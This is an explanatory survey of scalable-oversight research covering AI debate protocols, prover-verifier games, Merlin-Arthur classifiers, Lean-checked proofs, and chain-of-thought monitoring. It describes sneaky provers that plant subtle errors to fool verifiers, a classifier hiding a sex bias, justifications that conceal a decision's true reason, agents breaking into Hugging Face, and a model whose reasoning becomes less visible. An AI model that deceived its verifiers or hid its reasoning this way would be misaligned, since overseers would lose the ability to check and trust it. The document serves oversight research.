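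The judge can read every step of such an argument, but the steps don't match the way the honest debater knows the answer. The physicist can judge the whole question by intuition but not step 614, so she can't tell the judge where to look. Defending her own answer is no easier. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the end of a branch, and they call this requirement probably unreasonable. Teaching the judge the expert's vocabulary might shorten the argument, but the expert's trust in those concepts may rest on experience that she can't put into an argument either.

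### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a weakness in the PSPACE theorem, which puts no limit on how much the debaters can compute. In the paper's version of debate, both the honest debater and the judge must work efficiently. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step, and a task as a list of instructions, some of which consult the oracle. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where one instruction is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws.

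Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements does not depend on $T$. Both bounds hold even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write every step in a form that Bob can check himself.

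People disagree about things like methodological flaws, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Alice might predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction. Small errors could still add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes that the task is $K$-Lipschitz, which means that if no oracle probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. With $K = 1$, the protocol as written still calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed step.

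This paper explicitly calls it a "key requirement, and limitation" that the debaters can write out their reasoning in natural language, in a form that careful human analysis could have judged. A model that relies on learned rules of thumb would have to expand each one into steps small enough for a human to follow, and the full record of its reasoning might be too long to write.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Alice write her own short version of the argument and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If her version has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps small enough for a person to judge, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob now has to choose among 1,000 steps that no person can judge directly. If one is wrong and neither debater knows which, the debate again has the problem of obfuscated arguments.

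### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

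Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the main claim is certainly false. If human judgement settles the next round, Alice gains the gap between the truth and Bob's probability when she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low, and loses that amount when she is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. This averages out to zero, so Alice, rather than Bob, now needs to know where the flaw is. In earlier rounds, the rules compare Bob's probability with the estimates he gives after the next split, so he can't change his position without risking a loss.

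When Alice is honest, Bob might lie about the main claim but be only slightly wrong about each subclaim, leaving her little to win. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the way a claim is split to be stable. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be discredited to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a $\rho$ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

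With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, expects to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. And for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average earnings to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. Bob's computation does grow with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, a factor of about a billion when $q$ is ten, so each split has to be narrow. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so whether training would find him is a separate question. A revision from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined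 stability wrongly.

The protocol rejects obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects true arguments that are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the protocol can't distinguish the two. An expert can now win if she can point to many pieces of evidence, most of which could fail without changing the conclusion. The physicist still can't win if her only readable argument is a long chain of steps, or if she can't answer the subclaims in it.

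An argument that survives a few errors may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover and a computer program as the verifier. It assumes that the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it are wrong. In the paper's most efficient protocol for this case, the verifier needs to check a number of judgements proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many the task involves. Some of the prover's messages are checksums, strings of bits that stop it from changing its earlier answers. No person could read these, but no one needs to, because people see only the few questions the verifier passes on. But the paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for all computations that consult an oracle. When the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier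 has to check them all.

### Hypotheses a person can read

Barnes and Christiano suggest that when a model's knowledge comes from data, overseers may need grounds for trusting what it has learned instead of verifying each answer through debate. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes explains a method Christiano proposed, in which people read the learned hypothesis and judge whether it is plausible. In her example, a network learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. It might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly but fails on a husky standing on grass.

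A person would find the rule absurd, and the method makes use of that reaction. It searches for a text $z$ of labelling instructions, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions $z$, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that someone following them would give photograph $x_i$ its known label $y_i$. Models trained to imitate human judgements estimate both. People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their labels.

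The method depends on people being able to understand $z$, and Barnes doubts that text will always be enough. Describing everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. Diagrams could help with dogs, but she is much less sure how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. She hopes amplification or debate could help people work through a very long text, though the method would then rely again on the protocols whose limits prompted the search for another method.

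She suggests instead that $z$ be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, for instance that neuron 327 detects dog ears. She imagines a blind person labelling the photographs, who would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel if they had only text. Labelled detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats would let that person work from the detectors' outputs without knowing how each one operates.

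The notes may be wrong, however. A note calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Barnes hopes that people would reject such a note when they saw that snow alone activates the detector and that ears, tail and coat have no effect. That check works because people know what a husky looks like. She leaves open what notes would let someone understand a network well enough to get at everything it knows, a problem closely related to what researchers now call eliciting latent knowledge.

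## Training a prover to write solutions a verifier can check

Imitative generalisation relies on people to judge whether a model's hypothesis is plausible. In prover–verifier training, a network judges instead, and the prover learns from its verdicts which messages convince it. The messages don't have to be prose, and the earliest experiments didn't use prose.

### A message made of 32 numbers

Anil and colleagues tested the game on a task called FindThePlus. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one small red or blue plus sign. The prover sees the whole image and always argues that the plus is blue. Its message is a list of 32 numbers that had no assigned meaning before training. The verifier sees parts of the image through four movable windows, and a simple calculation turns the 32 numbers into positions for the windows.

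A verifier can score well in training only because the prover's messages contain a "tell", an accidental difference between those sent with true claims and those sent with false ones. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tried to get it to accept false claims in two ways. In the first test, they kept training the prover. In the second, they adjusted the message's 32 numbers directly to raise the verifier's confidence as much as possible. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and it rejected every false claim in the first test and about 99% in the second. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim in both tests. These results come from the best of four training runs.

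The paper's theory concerns which player chooses a strategy first. If the verifier chooses first and the images appear only afterwards, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound, provided such a verifier is possible. If both players choose at once, a complete and sound pair is still an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores the prover, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The experiments used the simultaneous version because it is easier to compute. Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to classify the images itself, so that its early messages would carry some information and the verifier would be less likely to ignore them.

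A person can't read the 32 numbers in the prover's message, but the researchers could draw where the verifier's windows went. When the plus was blue, the prover sent the plus's position. When it was red, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no. The drawings make sense because the researchers built the verifier to use a message only to decide where and how to look, so a message could hardly be anything but directions. Anil and colleagues suggest that verifiers designed to resemble human perception might lead provers to produce proofs that people can interpret.

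### Evidence copied from the input

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) allow the prover to send only a piece of the input, such as a few pixels of an image or one entry from a person's record. One prover, Merlin, picks pieces that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the right label, while a second, Morgana, picks pieces that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which prover sent a piece and may answer "Don't know".

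Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a private code. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and all the images contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then label every image correctly, even though neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that only boats or only islands have.

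The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's choices. Take the piece he sends for some input, and ask how often inputs containing that piece have the same label. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, on average,

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to give the right label with Merlin's help, and $\varepsilon_s$ is how often Morgana gets him to give the wrong one. Both can be measured on test data. $B$ is the imbalance between the two classes, and $\alpha$ is Morgana's success relative to Merlin's on inputs where a convincing piece exists. Precision is at least 90% if the classes are balanced, Morgana is as capable as Merlin, $\kappa$ is 1, and both failure rates are 5%.

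The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, is harder to determine. In an example dataset, one class has six pictures of a single fish each and one picture of six fruits, and the other has six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can send fish for the first class and fruit for the second, and the scheme fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. But each fish appears once in each class, so finding it in a picture is no evidence of the picture's class. Here $\kappa$ is 6, and with the same 5% failure rates the guarantee would fall to 71%. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot yet confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$, though their measurements on handwritten digits are consistent with one.

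They also tested whether Merlin could hide a bias. Using census records, they trained the system to accept only men. Merlin sent one entry from each record and was penalized for sending the entry for sex. They had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could send them instead. When they did not require Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur discriminated successfully. When they did require it, Merlin went back to sending the entry for sex. A larger penalty suppressed this, but accuracy dropped to 45%, close to chance.

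People can read these messages, and since Arthur sees nothing else, he bases his decision on the entry Merlin sends. Readers can't tell from the entry why Merlin chose it. The theory covers only two classes and the tests used small datasets, but the decision depends more closely on the message here than in the later experiments with language models.

### School mathematics, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version of the game used grade-school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Both started from models lightly trained on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people.

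In each round, the verifier trains first. It starts from its original state and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using samples from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then starts from its own original state, and a prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt is a request for a subtle flaw as a "study aid". If the verifier scores a solution above the batch average, the prover's reward is the difference between the two when the answer suits its role, and the negative of that difference when it doesn't. Every solution below the average receives a fixed penalty.

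Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the prover's role ahead of convincing the verifier, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned the styles instead of the mathematics. With the main reward, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

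The sneaky prover's mistakes changed as the verifier improved. In one solution from the first round, a student spends 45 minutes on one exam and 90 on another. The prover adds these to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and concludes that the third exam took 33 minutes. A solution from a later round contains only one mistake. Two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The prover divides and gets 3.25 instead of just under 2.9, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that result.

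Verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but two of the three kinds of attack worked against a smaller verifier until the fifth round.

### What people made of the solutions

None of this training involved a human reader. To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the training rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the initial model's, although the helpful prover now solved considerably more problems.

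By contrast, a prover trained only to get the right answer wrote longer solutions because it solved each problem in several ways. Its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in correct answers. The contractors checking them became slower and less accurate, most of all on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

The evidence that people also find later sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The main test used a time limit to make people weaker judges, but most adults can solve these problems themselves in a few minutes. Its results may therefore not apply to oversight when the problems are beyond the judge's ability.

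Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' checkable prover at 60%, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues think this comparison may overstate the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a prover to write checkable solutions, because the prover had to work out the problem in the same text that the verifier scored.

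Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, placed prover–verifier games and related protocols in one framework, added new protocols, and ran tests that included checking code with language models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility without an adversary. They gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem correctly. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, more accurate models tended to write chains of thought that were less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B fit this pattern, ranking first for accuracy and eleventh for usefulness, but there were large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. High accuracy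 therefore doesn't rule out reasoning that a weaker model can use, though the study didn't test human readers.

### A translator that keeps the answer

Kim and Lee tried out the kind of translator that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. The translator receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites it for the verifier. A sneaky translator receives the same material plus the true answer, and tries to convince the verifier of a different one. Kim and Lee want the result to have these properties:

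- Completeness: whenever the translator's answer is correct, the verifier accepts its solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whatever produced it.
- Faithfulness: the translator's answer matches the solver's.

Kirchner and colleagues included correctness in their definition of completeness, so a prover had to solve every problem to be complete. The new definition allows a system to get some problems wrong and still be checkable on the ones it gets right. Kim and Lee prove that the translator and verifier have all three properties exactly when they are at an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first.

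The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, as solver and translator, and the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. It measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. Keeping the answer is not difficult, however, since the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

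The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary game using models, prompts and training methods that differed from the original's, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their translator also started from a complete worked solution, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem in text first. They acknowledge this difference may be another main cause of the gap.

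They report that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but no human readers tested them. The accuracy figures are also based on final answers, not on the verifier's verdicts. On the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, the translator had to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the translator is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator, and that only the verifier can keep the wrong answer from being accepted.

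### The same answer for different reasons

"Faithful" in this definition means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The prompt instructs the translator to use "the exact same reasoning" as the solver, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match and on the verifier's rating of how convincing the text is. A translator could therefore ignore the solver's working and write a new proof of the same answer without losing any reward.

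In one of Kim and Lee's samples, the translator leaves out the step that produced the answer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator writes that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but ends with 126. To tell the two solutions apart, the verifier has to work out that the answer should be the sum. A person can do that easily here, but the omission would matter more in a long proof. This one sample doesn't show how often translations leave out steps.

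A judge with a complete proof can check the answer without knowing the solver's reasoning. If a system claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. It doesn't matter how the system found them or whether the translator knew how, so an answer-faithful translator is enough for such questions.

A justification that a verifier accepts is not enough to show why the system acted as it did. Suppose a solver rejects a job applicant because she is a woman, and a translator has to justify the rejection. The translator might point out that she lacks a degree the job requires. That could be true and relevant, and a verifier could accept it, yet it would conceal the reason for the decision. In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, Arthur decides using only the entry he receives, whereas Kim and Lee's solver decides before the translator writes anything.

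A sound proof from the translator shows that the solver's answer is correct, but not that the solver's method is reliable. The solver may have used a shortcut that works only on familiar problems, so the proof doesn't tell a judge how far to trust the system on the next problem.

Rewarding a translator for being reasoning-faithful would require something to compare its text with. Kim and Lee's solver writes out its working, so a person or another model could check the translator's text against it step by step. The working may still omit computation that took place in the activations. If the solver wrote only its answer, the comparison would first require a way to read its activations, such as a translator trained on them.

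### Why checkable solutions were also readable

Neither completeness nor soundness requires a legible solution, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions legible to a small model also made them legible to human readers.

The models' starting point is probably much of the explanation. The prover and verifier had both learned from human writing, and a small penalty discouraged the prover from drifting from its initial style. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with models that had no extra training in mathematics and saw similar dynamics, but those models had also learned from human text. Kim and Lee explicitly prompted the translator to write clear steps that a human could check.

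Initial training on human text was not enough to keep solutions readable, though. The prover that became unintelligible when trained only for correctness had the same initial training and the same penalty. The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the prover filled its solutions with repeated statements that it would define useful concepts and notation. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor tuning caused both failures. In another variant, they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the pilot contractors showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. Human text seems to supply a readable style that a suitable verifier can help preserve.

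None of these experiments tried school mathematics with models that had never learned from text. FindThePlus comes closest, since both networks started without a language and ended up communicating in lists of numbers. In a game about word problems, such a pair might develop a code for the intermediate quantities. Soundness would force the code to carry real evidence about the problem, because a sneaky prover would exploit one that didn't, but the code would not need to resemble words.

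Researchers might still decipher such a code by watching what the verifier did with it, as Anil and colleagues did with the windows. That worked because the verifier was simple and the messages could do little except determine which part of the input it examined. A verifier able to follow long mathematical arguments would probably use messages in less obvious ways. Designers would then have to make the messages readable from the start, either by restricting them to pieces of the input, as with Merlin and Arthur, or by requiring a notation with public rules, such as a formal proof language.

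## Proofs checked by a machine

A formal proof language has public rules, so a judge doesn't have to learn from experience what a message means. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes formal proofs as arguments reduced to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Programs that do this are called proof assistants, and Lean is a widely used one. Machine-checked proof is the strongest candidate to replace readable argument, because a judge who trusts the checker can accept a proof without following it, no matter who wrote it or whether a rival has looked for mistakes.

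### What Lean checks and what a person must read

A theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

`swap` is only a name. The part between the name and `:=` is the statement, that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) a and b. The part after `:=` is the proof, which here applies a theorem already in Lean's library. The proof of another theorem might run to a million lines, and a reader could skip them all.

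Lean expands each proof into a complete record in which every step applies an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. If a step infers B from A and "A implies B", the kernel checks that the record contains proofs of both and that the two As match exactly. The AI system that found the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a bad step from any source. Only the kernel has to be correct, and it is small enough for programmers to inspect it and write independent versions. It can still contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through.

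A person still has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. The proof must also add no axioms of its own and never use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, but a program can check this.

Definitions can be misleading. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets an account fall below zero, and receives this:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
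    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof is correct, but natural numbers can't be negative, and Lean defines subtraction on them so that 50 − 80 is 0. The theorem therefore holds even when a customer takes 80 out of an account containing 50, and it shows nothing about whether the software would block the withdrawal. If the statement used `Int`, Lean's name for the integers, instead of `Nat`, it would mean what the bank intended, but it would be false. Nobody could prove it without adding the condition that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance.

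### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given its AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

Fewer than half came with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times gives 127 of the 372 problems, while the Xena post counts manuscripts and says that around 45% had some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the post as saying that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same manuscript, and OpenAI had never claimed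 otherwise.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is with the manuscripts that lack Lean verification.

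Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, with only one formally verified. His blog post recommends tests for Lean code written by AI, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on the release. The withdrawals therefore show that unformalised manuscripts contained errors, but they don't allow a reliable comparison with the formalised ones.

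Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof would have let him rely on the theorem, provided he could read the statement, but he would have learned nothing about why the theorem was true.

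The shortage of formal proofs may not last. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in some 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

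### A valid proof of something else

A model that turns a written proof into Lean is a translator, and Lean checks only part of its work. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

A user's proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and concluded that $p(x)$ is never negative. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0)$ is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem was true, so Lean accepted the new proof even though the user's argument was wrong.

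In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean code and found differences. One written lemma controls the derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

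If someone has stated the theorem correctly, Lean's test makes the translation faithful in its answer, but not in its reasoning. A mathematician who builds on an intermediate lemma in the written proof could be relying on something that Lean never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Their result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with its code, as they did, though they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

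Just checking whether the theorem's statement matches the announced result can also take experts weeks. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists reviewed about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They focused on whether the Lean theorem matched the problem.

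The difficult part turned out to be establishing what the formal theorem meant, which no kernel can settle. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Peter Woit still objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only what the official description of the prize problem calls "weak-existence", which doesn't count as a solution without proof of further properties.

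### Short certificates and human checkers

Some answers have proofs short enough to check without a proof assistant. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. As a certificate, it supplies the pair of integers −3 and 7. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers, since 1,071 is 51 × 21 and 462 is 22 × 21, and then that

$$(-3) \times 1071 + 7 \times 462 = 21.$$

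Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. Checking the answer takes a few multiplications.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) train models to prove each answer to a verifier in this sense, and call them self-proving models. Their verifier is a fixed procedure specified by hand, whereas prover–verifier training has to train its verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the verifier has to guard against false proofs from every possible prover, but the model's success at proving its answers is only an average over some distribution of questions. A user can therefore rely on an accepted answer even if the model often fails to produce a proof.

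*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes a person the verifier and allows for human mistakes. The person asks the model for details, checks them one at a time, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. If enough checks pass within a fixed number of rounds, the person accepts the claim. The paper calls this verifiability without transparency, because the person tests the claim's consequences or a supporting derivation without needing to know how the model reached the claim.

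The guarantee against false claims depends on how often the check in each round would pass a false claim even if carried out perfectly, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. For example, a standard test of a claimed product of two large tables of numbers multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. If the person makes a mistake in at most 2% of checks, a false claim passes a round at most 52% of the time. The model is assumed to supply whatever the person asks for in the last column.

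| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |

Additional checks protect against false claims but give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. The bound on false acceptance holds whatever strategy the model uses, provided both error rates are correct. The first rate for this test comes from mathematics, but other checks can be much weaker. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict.

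The second rate depends on the person's expertise, effort and fatigue, and the paper doesn't measure it. Its simulations used a second language model as the verifier on difficult exam questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Questions without a formal statement

Formal proof suits questions that people can state exactly, such as whether a program meets its specification or an algorithm finishes within a given number of steps. But even a simple specification can leave something out. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

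Claims about the physical world need evidence beyond a proof. Engineers can prove that the pressure in a mathematical model of a reactor stays below a limit, but only measurements can show whether the real reactor behaves like the model.

To prove that a plan is safe, someone would have to define every outcome that counts as unsafe and describe the world precisely enough to work out which outcomes the plan could cause. Proof could still settle parts of the question, such as whether a program in the plan can open a certain file. Honesty is harder to define. The debater who blames neglected maintenance for a bridge's damage can do so using only true statements, so proving each statement would not show that the whole account was honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a similar limit because its model excludes statements without a definite truth value.

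A rival model might help people find mistakes in a formal statement. One model could propose a specification for the bank's software, and the rival could look for a program that meets the specification but does something the bank would never want, such as letting a customer withdraw 80 from an account containing 50. A bank manager could understand that counterexample without reading any Lean.

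## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

A judge can accept a machine-checked proof without knowing how the model found it. For questions that nobody can state formally, overseers have had the model's chain of thought to help them. OpenAI said in 2025 that reading it had helped catch misbehaviour in a model during training (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and much of what is known about the attack comes from their chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and can do more without writing any.

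### What OpenAI has confirmed

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved Astra's performance but made it reveal less of its "thinking". The article's source, an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, called the technique recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next word.

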